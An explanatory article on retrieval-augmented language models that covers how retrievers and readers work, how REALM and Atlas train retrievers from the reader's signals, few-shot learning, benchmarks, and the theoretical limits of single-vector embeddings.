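# Retrieval-augmented language models: how they work, their advantages, and whether they can learn from few examples

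## What is a retrieval-augmented language model?

A retrieval-augmented language model looks up passages in an external collection of text, such as Wikipedia, and uses them to predict or generate text. Part of its knowledge is outside the model, in documents that people can read, replace or extend. An ordinary language model has only the knowledge stored during training in its parameters, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. Chatbots that search the web or a company's files before answering use the same idea, usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

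By 2021 researchers credited these models with three advantages: developers could update a model's knowledge by changing the collection, users could inspect the passages behind an answer, and a fairly small model could compete with a much larger one on factual questions. Nobody had yet shown convincingly that such a model could learn a new task from a few examples, as the largest ordinary language models could. In *Atlas*, Izacard, Lewis and colleagues (2022) asked whether a model must store many facts in its parameters to learn this way, or whether the facts can be stored elsewhere.

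### Language models and the facts in their parameters

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it gives every possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, developers take a large body of unlabelled text, hide part of it, and adjust the parameters so that the model gives the hidden part a higher probability. Some models always predict the next token, while others fill gaps anywhere in a passage, a method called masked language modelling. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on labelled examples of one task, such as questions paired with answers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot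 Learners* that this usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

Facts enter the parameters as a by-product of pre-training. In *REALM*, Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020) give the example of the sentence "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", which the model BERT correctly completes with "pound". Filling such gaps correctly improves the training score, so training adjusts the parameters to make correct answers more likely. The drawback is that it is hard to tell what a network has stored, or where. The network's size also limits how much it can store, so Guu and colleagues argue that covering more facts means training a larger network.

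Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, measured how far this can go. They took T5, a family of Google models that turn an input text into an output text, fine-tuned them to answer questions, and gave them no other text to consult. A model that works this way is a closed-book model, by analogy with an exam. One of the tests was Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine. Its open-domain version keeps only the questions with short answers, of at most five tokens, and withholds the Wikipedia page where the answer stands. The measure was exact match: the share of questions for which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer after simple normalisation, such as ignoring capitals and punctuation. Guu and colleagues list the scores beside the size of each model:

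| T5 model | Parameters | Exact match on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 223 million | 27.0 |
| Large | 738 million | 29.8 |
| 11B | 11.3 billion | 34.5 |

A roughly 50-fold increase in size raised the score by 7.5 points, or a little over four points for each tenfold increase, and the largest model still got about two in three questions wrong. Roberts and colleagues still had reason to be encouraged, because the largest T5 narrowly beat the best earlier system that looked up its answers, which scored 33.3. However, that system had 330 million parameters, about a thirty-fourth as many. Additional pre-training on filling in names and dates raised the 11-billion-parameter model's score modestly, to 36.6, so increasing size was not the only way to improve results.

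A model can also struggle to use the information it has stored. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports experiments in which BART, another pre-trained model, had difficulty remembering details from the text it was trained on and answering questions even about the details it did remember. A larger network may help with the first problem but leave much of the second in place.

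### A corpus, a retriever and a reader

The alternative is to keep many of the facts as text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the knowledge in a model's trained parameters, also called weights. Non-parametric memory is knowledge in an external store, which the system reads when needed and its operators can replace without retraining the model. A retrieval-augmented model has both. It still needs parametric memory, if only to understand the question and write a grammatical answer, and in practice that memory also holds many facts.

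The external store is the corpus, cut into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A component called the retriever scores the passages against the input and returns the few that score highest. Lewis and colleagues retrieved five or ten passages per input during training. Many retrievers score passages using embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network produces from texts, with similar vectors for related texts. The system computes the embeddings of all passages in advance and stores them in an index built for fast search. A language model called the reader then takes the input and the retrieved passages and produces the output.

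A short formula describes the arrangement. Let x be the input, y a possible output and z a passage. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|z,x)

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to passage z given input x, and p(y|z,x) is the probability that the reader assigns to output y given both the input and that passage. Guu and colleagues call this procedure "retrieve-then-predict". Because the system isn't told which passage is right, it averages the reader's probabilities over the candidate passages, weighting each by its retrieval probability.

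Suppose the question is "What is the currency of the UK?" and the corpus has just two passages, one about sterling and one about the euro. The retriever gives the sterling passage a probability of 0.7 and the euro passage 0.3. With the sterling passage in front of it, the reader gives the answer "pound" a probability of 0.9; with the euro passage, only 0.1. The probability of "pound" is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

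If the retriever's probabilities were reversed, with 0.3 for the sterling passage and 0.7 for the euro passage, the same reader would give "pound" a probability of only 0.34. Even a perfect retriever could not raise this above 0.9, because that is the probability the reader gives "pound" when it has the right passage. A wrong answer can therefore come from either component, and the final score alone is not enough to identify which.

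Summing over millions of passages would take far too long, so Guu and colleagues sum over only the few with the highest retrieval probability. This is a reasonable approximation if almost all the others have a probability close to zero. In some other systems, the reader processes all the retrieved passages together and produces one answer without computing the sum, but the retriever and reader have the same roles.

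### Learning from few examples

Few-shot learning means learning a task from very few examples, about 5 to 64 in the experiments relevant here. The term covers two procedures that work very differently.

Few-shot fine-tuning uses the examples to update the model's weights. The training works as it does with a large dataset, except that the model sees the same few examples repeatedly, so it may fit their accidental features. Izacard and colleagues used this procedure, typically with 64 examples of a task.

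In-context learning means putting examples of a task in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. For translation, the prompt might contain several English sentences, each followed by its French version, and then a final English sentence without one. The model continues the text, and the most probable continuation is a French translation. Brown and colleagues brought this method to prominence with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. They left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its pre-training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training, which is closer to recognition.

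The difference matters when comparing results, because "few-shot" can describe two quite different experiments. Brown and colleagues use the term only for in-context learning, whereas the 64-example scores of Izacard and colleagues come from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights and normally produces a separate version of the model for each task. In-context learning avoids both, but its examples take up room in the prompt that a retrieval-augmented model may need for retrieved passages.

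### Tests and measures

Papers on these models often use four tests besides Natural Questions. One is TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with answers and supporting documents that its makers gathered automatically from Wikipedia and the web. In the open-domain setting, models have to find the evidence themselves, and they are again usually scored by exact match.

FEVER tests fact checking. The model reads a claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or does not contain enough information to settle it. Izacard and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Bermuda Triangle is in the western Himalayas. The score is accuracy, the share of claims the model labels correctly.

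KILT (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020), short for Knowledge Intensive Language Tasks, is a suite of eleven datasets that all use the same copy of Wikipedia from August 2019, so one corpus and one index can serve every task. The suite covers question answering, fact checking, dialogue, entity linking (deciding which Wikipedia page a name refers to) and slot filling (completing a fact such as where a given person studied). It includes its own versions of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and FEVER. To make sure the evidence was in the corpus, Petroni and colleagues removed an average of 18 per cent of the development and test data (not counting entity linking). They also removed claims with too little evidence to judge, so KILT's version of FEVER has two possible labels instead of three. Scores on the KILT version of a test are therefore not comparable with scores on the original.

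MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions from real examinations in 57 subjects, from high-school mathematics to professional law. Its makers suggest giving a model five examples per subject. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right. Unlike the other tests, MMLU has many questions that require reasoning or calculation, for which a passage from an encyclopedia may not help much.

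Exact match is strict and somewhat crude. If the only reference answer is "pound", the answer "pound sterling" counts as wrong. The measure is popular largely because it is easy to compute and requires no judgment, but it suits only questions with short answers.

Researchers use perplexity to measure how poorly a model predicts running text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 100 words, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 100. Perplexities are comparable only when models are tested on the same text, divided into the same units.

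### Where the idea came from

Retrieval-augmented language models have two ancestors, one in question answering and one in language modelling.

Systems that answer questions by searching a collection of documents are much older than neural language models; the annual TREC competitions had question-answering tasks by 1999. *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) set out the design that later work adopted. Its system, DrQA, had a retriever that compared words and word pairs in the question with those in about five million Wikipedia articles and returned five articles. A neural network then read the paragraphs of those articles and selected the text most likely to be the answer.

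Chen and colleagues also measured how much harder the task becomes when the system has to search. They used SQuAD, a dataset whose questions people had written while looking at a particular Wikipedia paragraph. Given that paragraph, DrQA's reader matched the correct answer exactly on 69.5 per cent of questions. This fell to 49.4 per cent when it was given the whole article, and to 27.1 per cent when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. Poor retrieval does not explain the whole drop, because the five retrieved articles contained the answer in 77.8 per cent of cases. The reader often picked a sentence on the right topic that contained the wrong answer. Some errors arose because the questions could be ambiguous without the original paragraph. Only the reader was a trained network, while the retriever compared words using fixed rules. Chen and colleagues named training the two together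 as an obvious next step.

The other ancestor is the cache language model, which Roland Kuhn proposed for speech recognition in 1988. It exploits the fact that a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear again. The word "tiger" makes up 2.8 per cent of the Wikipedia article on tigers and 0.0037 per cent of Wikipedia as a whole, a difference of some 750 times. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, adapted the idea to neural networks. As their model works through a text, it stores pairs: the network's internal vector at each point, and the word that came next. To predict a new word, it compares the current vector with the stored ones and favours the words that followed in similar contexts. It then mixes this prediction with the network's own:

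p(w) = (1 − λ) · p_network(w) + λ · p_cache(w)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the cache receives. On a small collection of Wikipedia articles, a cache of 2,000 words reduced perplexity from 99.3 to 68.9 without any further training. When the network was trained on about fifty times as much text, the same cache helped less, reducing perplexity from 48.7 to 40.8.

A cache of this kind covers only the last few thousand words. In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) removed this limit by storing every earlier context, millions in all, and using approximate search to find the nearest ones quickly. The larger cache helped mainly when the useful context was far away. On news text from 2007, whose sentences were shuffled, it reduced perplexity from 220.9 to 166.5, while a cache of recent words brought no significant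 gain. On intact Wikipedia articles, a network trained on news did slightly better with the short cache (316.5) than with the unbounded one (337.4).

These two lines of work converged between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, Khandelwal and colleagues built kNN-LM, which combined the cache idea with the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and enlarged the memory to billions of tokens. REALM and RAG, both from 2020, retrieved passages and then read them, as question-answering systems did, but their retrievers were neural networks that learned from whether the passages helped the model that read them. DeepMind's RETRO, released at the end of 2021, used a corpus of trillions of tokens and a language model redesigned to take retrieved text as an input.

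## How does the retriever find useful passages, and how does it learn to?

A retriever has to pick a few passages out of millions, usually in a fraction of a second. DrQA's retriever compares words, while those in REALM and RAG compare embeddings. Embeddings can connect a question to a passage that shares few of its words, but only after training has given related texts similar vectors. The training signal can come from people who have marked the right passage for each question, from unlabelled text, or from the reader, which predicts better when it is given a useful passage. Training through the reader is the most relevant to few-shot learning, because a task with 64 examples normally supplies inputs and outputs but no marked passages.

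### Matching words

The standard word-matching method is BM25, which dates from the 1990s and is still widely used. It scores a passage by adding up points for each query word the passage contains. Words that are rare in the corpus add more than common ones. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and a correction for length keeps long passages from scoring well merely because they contain more words. The system stores an inverted index, which lists the passages containing each word, so it can skip every passage that shares no word with the query.

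BM25 needs no training examples, only values for two settings that control how much word repetition and passage length affect the score. But it doesn't count synonyms as matches. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage about Sala Baker, the actor who played the villain Sauron. The passage answers the question, but BM25 doesn't match its word "villain" with "bad guy" in the question.

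### Comparing embeddings

Most embedding retrievers are dual encoders. One neural network turns the query into a vector, and a second network (or the same one) turns each passage into a vector of the same length, often 768 numbers. The relevance score is the inner product of the two vectors, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

f(x, z) = E_query(x) · E_passage(z)

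The formula for p(y|x) in the previous section needs probabilities, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into them:

p(z|x) = exp f(x, z) / Σ_z′ exp f(x, z′)

The probability the retriever gives each passage depends only on the differences between the passages' scores. In the currency example, the sterling passage gets a probability of 0.7 and the euro passage 0.3 whenever the sterling passage scores about 0.85 higher, because exp(0.85) is about 2.3, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.3.

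A cross-encoder, a network that processes the query and passage together, can estimate relevance more accurately than a dual encoder because it can relate individual words of the two texts. But it would have to process every passage again for each new query. In a dual encoder, the passage embeddings do not depend on the query, so the system can compute them in advance. When a query arrives, the system embeds only the query and finds the passages with the largest inner products. The softmax does not change their order, so the search can skip it.

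Computing 21 million inner products for every query would still be slow, so most systems use approximate search. One common method links each vector to some of its neighbours in advance. The search then follows these links towards higher scores. It examines only a small part of the index, so it may miss a good passage. Karpukhin and colleagues processed 995 questions per second with an index of this kind in memory. Their BM25 software processed 23.7 per second on each processor thread, but it read its index from files, so the comparison is not quite even. But computing the embeddings for 21 million passages took 8.8 hours on eight graphics processors, and building the index took another 8.5 hours, whereas an inverted index took about half an hour.

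### Learning from marked passages

The system that Karpukhin and colleagues built, DPR (dense passage retriever), learns from questions that come with a relevant passage. Both of its encoders start as copies of BERT. For a question q with a relevant passage p⁺ and irrelevant passages p⁻₁, …, p⁻ₙ, training reduces the loss

L = −log [ exp f(q, p⁺) / ( exp f(q, p⁺) + Σ_j exp f(q, p⁻_j) ) ]

The fraction is the softmax probability of the right passage among the candidates, so the loss approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. Researchers call this kind of loss contrastive because minimizing it raises the scores of matching pairs relative to mismatched ones.

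The choice of irrelevant passages, or negatives, matters a great deal. DPR takes most of them from the training batch. In a batch of 128 questions, each paired with its own passage, the other 127 passages can serve as negatives for a given question, and the system has already embedded them. These are often easy to reject because they concern other topics, so DPR adds a harder negative for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. Karpukhin and colleagues compared several choices of negatives on development questions from Natural Questions. They measured top-20 accuracy, the share of questions for which at least one of the top 20 passages contains the answer.

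| Negatives for each question | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 7, from anywhere in the training set | 63.1 |
| 7, from the same batch | 69.1 |
| 127, from the same batch | 73.0 |
| 127, from the same batch, plus one BM25 negative per question, shared across the batch | 78.0 |

On the test questions, DPR reached 78.4 per cent and BM25 59.1 per cent. The same type of reader answered 41.5 per cent of the questions correctly with DPR's passages and 32.6 per cent with BM25's, a gain about half as large as the gain in retrieval. BM25 did better on SQuAD (68.8 against 63.2), whose questions tend to reuse the words of their source passages.

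DPR needs only modest annotation. A version trained on just 1,000 questions beat BM25 on the development set. Where a dataset had answers but no marked passages, as with TriviaQA, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer. Doing the same on Natural Questions lowered the score by only about one point. Annotators also overlook many relevant passages, which training may then treat as negatives. *RocketQA* (2020) addresses this by using a cross-encoder to label unlabelled data and help remove false negatives from the hard negatives.

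The larger problem is transfer to new kinds of text. DPR lost only three to five points when Karpukhin and colleagues trained it on Natural Questions and tested it on two other sets of short factual questions. But BEIR, a collection of 18 retrieval datasets, is more varied and includes material such as scientific papers and financial questions. Its usual measure is nDCG@10, which is higher when a retriever places relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. DPR averages 25.5 on BEIR by this measure, and BM25 averages 43.0.

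### Learning from unlabelled text

*Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* (Izacard, Caron and colleagues, 2021) introduced Contriever, a retriever trained without questions or marked passages. It uses DPR's contrastive loss but divides each score by a constant, the temperature, which controls how sharply the softmax favours the highest scores. To make a matching pair, training cuts two random stretches from the same document and deletes 10 per cent of the words in each. Stretches from other documents are the negatives.

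The Inverse Cloze Task, an older way of making pairs, takes a sentence out of a passage, uses it as the query, and trains the retriever to find the passage it came from. The query and the passage usually have no text in common. Random stretches can overlap, which encourages the network to learn exact word matches as well as similar meanings. In the Contriever experiments, random stretches worked better than the Inverse Cloze Task.

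More negatives also helped on average, but a batch can hold only so many. Contriever keeps a queue of embeddings from earlier batches and uses them as negatives again. Embeddings from an older state of the network would fit badly with those from its current state if the network changed quickly. A second copy of the network, which changes slowly, therefore produces the embeddings in the queue. After each step its parameters move a little way towards those of the main network:

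θ_slow ← m · θ_slow + (1 − m) · θ_main

with m between 0 and 1. The queue is a matter of scale more than of quality. With 4,096 negatives either way, ordinary batches scored slightly higher than the queue on eight BEIR datasets (31.9 against 30.1 on nDCG@10), but the queue can grow without a larger batch.

Izacard and colleagues compared Contriever with other retrievers on question answering:

| Retriever | Training signal | Top-20, Natural Questions | Top-20, TriviaQA |
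|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Cloze Task | unlabelled text | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| BM25 | none | 62.9 | 76.4 |
| Contriever | unlabelled text | 67.8 | 74.2 |
| DPR | questions with passages | 78.4 | 79.4 |

The BM25 scores here come from a later, stronger run than the one in the DPR experiments, which scored only 66.9 on TriviaQA. The stronger run cuts DPR's lead on that dataset from 12.5 points to 3. On BEIR, Contriever placed more of the relevant passages in its top 100 than BM25 did on 11 of 15 datasets, although BM25 still ordered the first ten better. The top-100 result matters more for a reader that uses many passages and pays little attention to their order. One of the datasets on which Contriever clearly lost was about COVID-19, which did not exist when Contriever's training text was gathered. *Unsupervised Dense Retrieval with Relevance-Aware Contrastive Pre-Training* (2023) reports improvements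 on 10 of the 15 datasets and still calls BM25 a strong baseline.

Unsupervised training also gives the retriever a good starting point for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the 729 training queries of SciFact, a set of scientific claims, Contriever scored 84.0 on nDCG@10. A retriever that started from plain BERT scored 75.2, and BM25, which cannot learn from examples, scored 66.5. Atlas starts from Contriever and continues training it with signals from its reader.

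### Learning from the reader

REALM showed how a reader can supply such signals without labels for which passages are useful. During training, the system hides part of a sentence, retrieves passages, and adjusts the retriever and reader to raise p(y|x), the probability of the hidden words y given the remaining text x. If a passage makes the hidden words easier to predict, the retriever should score it higher next time.

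The adjustment follows from the formula p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|z,x). Training changes the parameters in the direction of the gradient, the direction in which log p(y|x) rises fastest. For the retriever's parameters, Guu and colleagues derive

∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_z r(z) · ∇f(x, z), where r(z) = [ p(y|z,x) / p(y|x) − 1 ] · p(z|x)

The weight r(z) determines how much a training step changes the score of passage z, and in which direction. It is positive exactly when p(y|z,x) exceeds p(y|x), meaning the reader assigns the correct output y a higher probability with this passage than it does on average over the retriever's choices.

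In the currency example, the retriever gave the sterling passage 0.7 and the euro passage 0.3, the reader gave "pound" 0.9 and 0.1, and the average was 0.66. The weights are

r(sterling) = (0.9 / 0.66 − 1) × 0.7 ≈ +0.25

r(euro) = (0.1 / 0.66 − 1) × 0.3 ≈ −0.25

Training raises the score of the sterling passage and lowers that of the euro passage. The weights add up to zero because a softmax can only move probability from some passages to others. By Bayes' rule, r(z) equals p(z|y,x) − p(z|x), the probability of the passage once the answer is known minus its probability beforehand. If the retriever's probabilities were reversed, the sterling passage would start at 0.3 and its weight would be about +0.49, so this worse retriever would get a bigger correction.

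The same formula implies that the retriever learns slowly from a useful passage to which it gives a low probability. If a passage raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9, but the retriever gives it a probability of only 0.001, its weight is about 0.008. If the passage does not reach the top few at all, the system never reads it and its weight is zero. Guu and colleagues show that when one passage makes the answer certain and every other passage makes it impossible, the update is identical to supervised training with that passage marked as correct. The reader's predictions then in effect replace an annotator's labels, though only for passages that the retriever could already find.

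This leads to a cold-start problem. An untrained retriever returns unrelated passages, so the reader learns to predict without them. Then p(y|z,x) is the same for every passage, so every r(z) is zero and the retriever cannot improve. REALM avoids this by first training the retriever on the Inverse Cloze Task and starting the reader from BERT.

The choice of hidden words also matters. If the hidden word is "of", the model can predict it from the rest of the sentence, so no passage gets credit for helping. Guu and colleagues instead hid names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", using a tagging program to find the names and a simple pattern to find the dates. They call this salient span masking. Some of these names and dates can still be predicted without outside knowledge, so REALM adds an empty passage to the candidates, which can receive the credit when retrieval is unnecessary.

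If the training sentences come from the same Wikipedia corpus that the retriever searches, the retriever could return the passage a sentence came from, which contains the hidden words. That passage would get a large positive weight, training the retriever to look for identical strings. To prevent this, REALM excludes the source passage from the candidates.

The last difficulty is that every training step changes the passage encoder, so the stored embeddings no longer match it. Re-embedding REALM's 13 million passages after each step would be far too slow. REALM therefore runs two programs in parallel. One trains the model, while the other re-embeds the whole corpus with a recent copy of the parameters and produces a new index about once every 500 steps. The index is slightly stale between refreshes, but REALM uses it only to choose the top candidates. It then recomputes their scores with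 the current parameters, so the gradient for those passages is up to date.

Guu and colleagues removed or altered these parts one at a time and tested each version on the Natural Questions development set. They measured exact match and, before any fine-tuning on questions, how often the top five retrieved passages contained the answer.

| Version | Exact match | Answer in top 5, before fine-tuning |
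|---|---|---|
| REALM in full | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| Hiding random stretches of text | 35.3 | 26.1 |
| Hiding random single tokens | 32.3 | 24.2 |
| Refreshing the index 30 times less often | 28.7 | 15.1 |
| No joint pre-training (the earlier system ORQA) | 31.3 | 13.9 |

With the very stale index, the model answered fewer questions correctly than ORQA, which had no joint pre-training. Joint training can therefore do harm if the index falls too far behind. Guu and colleagues also swapped components between the two systems. REALM's retriever with ORQA's reader scored 37.4, and ORQA's retriever with REALM's reader scored 35.3. Both components had improved, and the better retriever alone accounted for most of the gain.

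DPR, published shortly after REALM, reached 41.5 exact match on Natural Questions without joint training, against REALM's best of 40.4. It used about 59,000 training questions from that dataset. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained DPR's retriever and reader jointly, the score fell to 39.8. REALM did better on two smaller datasets when DPR was trained on each alone. On WebQuestions, which has about 3,400 training questions, REALM scored up to 40.7 and DPR 34.6. On CuratedTREC, which has about 1,400, REALM scored up to 46.8 and DPR 25.9. When DPR could also train on the larger datasets, it reached 42.4 and 49.4, above REALM's scores. Joint pre-training therefore seems to help most when labelled questions are scarce, as they are in few-shot learning.

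### Four ways to turn the reader's behaviour into a training signal

In *Atlas*, Izacard and colleagues compared four objectives for training a retriever using a reader's behaviour. Each needs only pairs of inputs and outputs, which can come from a labelled task or from unlabelled text, such as a Wikipedia heading and the section beneath it. Each uses only the K passages that the retriever currently ranks highest, and treats the reader's behaviour as fixed when adjusting the retriever. The reader learns separately, from its ordinary prediction loss. The objectives differ in how they measure a passage's usefulness.

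Attention distillation uses the reader's internals. A transformer builds its output from weighted sums of vectors that represent the input tokens, and the weights are called attention scores. The idea, which Izacard and Grave had introduced earlier, is that a passage whose tokens get high scores probably mattered to the answer. Atlas multiplies each score by the length of the token's vector, because a high score on a tiny vector contributes little. It averages these products over each passage and applies a softmax, which gives a target distribution p_attn. Training then brings the retriever's probabilities closer to the target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

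KL(p_attn ‖ p_retr) = Σ_k p_attn(d_k) · log [ p_attn(d_k) / p_retr(d_k) ]

EMDR², which Sachan and colleagues introduced in 2021, stays closest to REALM. It maximises

log Σ_k p_LM(a | q, d_k) · p_retr(d_k | q)

where q is the input, a the correct output and p_LM the reader's probability. This is REALM's sum, used to train the retriever alone. To maximise it, the retriever would have to put all its probability on the one passage with which the reader does best.

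Perplexity distillation starts from the same reader probabilities but turns them into a target for the whole distribution:

p_k = p_LM(a | d_k, q) / Σ_i p_LM(a | d_i, q)

Suppose the reader gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when it sees the first passage, 0.8 with the second and 0.1 with the third. EMDR² trains the retriever towards assigning the passages probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, although the second is nearly as good as the first. Perplexity distillation trains it towards 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. This target loses less information when several passages are useful, as they often are in a corpus the size of Wikipedia.

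Leave-one-out perplexity distillation measures how much worse the prediction becomes without a passage. The reader predicts the output from all K passages except d_k, and the less likely the correct output becomes, the higher the target probability of d_k. This suits a reader that normally processes many passages together, whereas EMDR² and perplexity distillation test it on one passage at a time. However, it takes more computation and can undervalue duplicates. If two passages both contain the answer, removing either one changes little, so both may get a target probability no higher than that of an irrelevant passage. Attention distillation also scores the passages together, using attention values the reader already computes, but high attention is only indirect evidence that a passage improved the answer.

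Izacard and colleagues found joint pre-training with objectives of this kind crucial to Atlas's few-shot scores.

### Keeping the index up to date

Whenever training changes the passage encoder, the index becomes out of date, and in few-shot fine-tuning, rebuilding it takes disproportionately long for the number of examples. Izacard and colleagues estimate how long by assuming that the time to process a passage is proportional to the number of parameters. Let N be the number of passages in the index, P_R and P_LM the number of parameters in the retriever and the reader, B the number of examples in a batch, and K the number of passages the reader processes for each example. One training step of the reader then takes 4 · B · K · P_LM units of time, where the factor of 4 accounts for computing the gradients as well as the predictions, and rebuilding the index takes N · P_R units.

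| Strategy | Extra cost relative to training the reader | In the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the index every R steps | N · P_R / (4 · B · K · P_LM · R) | about 30% |
| Fetch L passages and re-rank them with the current retriever | L · P_R / (4 · K · P_LM) | 10% |
| Train only the query encoder | 0 | 0% |

The example uses 37 million passages, batches of 64 training examples, 20 passages per training example, a reader 25 times the size of the retriever, and an index rebuild every 1,000 steps. For re-ranking, L is ten times K. With these figures, one rebuild takes as much computation as 289 training steps. That is tolerable in a long pre-training run, but hard to justify for a task with only 64 examples, which fit into one batch.

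Re-ranking avoids most of this computation. The system fetches, say, 200 passages with the old index, embeds them again with the current encoder, and passes the best 20 to the reader. Re-ranking fails once the encoder has changed so much that the best passages are no longer among the 200, and the index must then be rebuilt.

Query-side fine-tuning freezes the passage encoder and trains only the query encoder, so the index never becomes stale. The retriever can learn to place a new kind of query near the right passages, but it cannot rearrange the passages themselves. REALM was fine-tuned on questions this way, and RETRO keeps its whole retriever frozen. Izacard and colleagues found that with large training sets, the effect of freezing the passage encoder varied greatly from task to task. In most of their few-shot settings, it made little difference and sometimes helped slightly, perhaps because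 a few dozen examples are too few to improve on the existing arrangement of millions of passages.

### How much can a single vector represent?

All the dual encoders described so far compress a passage into one vector, whatever it contains. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that this limits which sets of passages a retriever can return. Take n passages and require that for every possible set of k of them there is some query vector that returns exactly that set. Require also a margin: all vectors have length 1, and each passage in the set must score at least 2γ higher than every passage outside it. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

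d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k passages from n. The proof is short. If two queries return different sets, there are two passages that they rank in opposite orders, and the margin then forces the query vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere in d dimensions.

For ordinary question answering, the bound is easy to meet. With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, it requires 12 dimensions for sets of 2, 52 for sets of 10 and 425 for sets of 100, while most embeddings have between 768 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues argue that the true requirement is much higher. They optimised the vectors directly, without any text or encoder, to make every pair of passages retrievable, and added passages until this failed. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that it would fail at 1.7 million passages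 with 768 dimensions and at 250 million with 4,096.

*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, by Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), gives a more optimistic answer. If any positive margin will do, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for a corpus of any size, so five dimensions suffice for sets of 2. But the margin may be extremely small. For a million passages, their analysis guarantees only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, which no stored embedding could preserve. The best margin possible in any number of dimensions is about 1/(2√k), and a number of dimensions proportional to k · log(n/k) is enough to come close to it. That number grows only logarithmically with the corpus size n.

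This also casts doubt on the more alarming figures in the earlier work. For sets of 100, the best possible margin is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions could provide the margin of 0.1 that Weller and colleagues assumed. The breaking points are also uncertain because they depend on the loss. When Bangachev and colleagues optimised vectors directly, a sigmoid-based loss succeeded in far fewer dimensions than a contrastive loss like the one Weller and colleagues had used.

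Real retrievers nevertheless fail on simple tasks. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of what fictional people like and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X". Each query has two correct descriptions, and together the queries cover nearly all possible pairs of 46 people. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the correct descriptions in their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. When the test included only the 46 relevant descriptions, the best embedding model still placed fewer than 60 per cent of the correct ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, made no mistakes when given those 46 descriptions and all 1,000 queries in a single prompt. BM25's success depended on exact words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the descriptions with synonyms, its score fell by 89 per cent, compared with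 39 per cent for one of the embedding models.

Directly optimised vectors solve the 46-person version in 12 dimensions, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain these failures. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, traced the problem to the query encoder. They froze the passage embeddings of 20 datasets and computed, for each query separately, a vector that ranked the correct passages as high as possible. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors found at least 95 per cent of the correct passages. Trained query encoders rarely found more than 50 per cent and often found less than 25. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, a fine-tuned encoder with 4 billion parameters found 98 per cent of the correct passages for its training queries but 25 per cent for new ones.

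The 95 per cent figure is a generous upper bound, because the method is given the correct passages in advance. If a query has a single correct passage and all passage vectors have the same length, that passage's own vector is already a perfect query. The sharp drop between training queries and new queries is stronger evidence, although Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that it partly reflects their fine-tuning set-up. They also proved that such an obstacle can be fundamental. In an artificial task they built, a small network can retrieve perfectly, but any learning method that relies on aggregate statistics of the training data needs exponentially many of those statistics to do better than chance.

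One way to ease the difficulty is to keep a vector for every token. ColBERT, a retriever from 2020, does this for queries and passages alike. It compares each query vector with all the vectors of a passage, keeps the largest inner product, and combines these maxima:

S(Q, P) = (1/L) · Σ_{q∈Q} max_{p∈P} (q · p)

where L is the number of query vectors. The word "Sauron" in a query can then match "Sauron" in a passage directly, however much else the passage contains. After fine-tuning on LIMIT, a model of this type found 99.8 per cent of the correct descriptions for new queries in the experiments of Wikum and colleagues. The 4-billion-parameter single-vector model, fine-tuned on the same queries, found 6.8 per cent.

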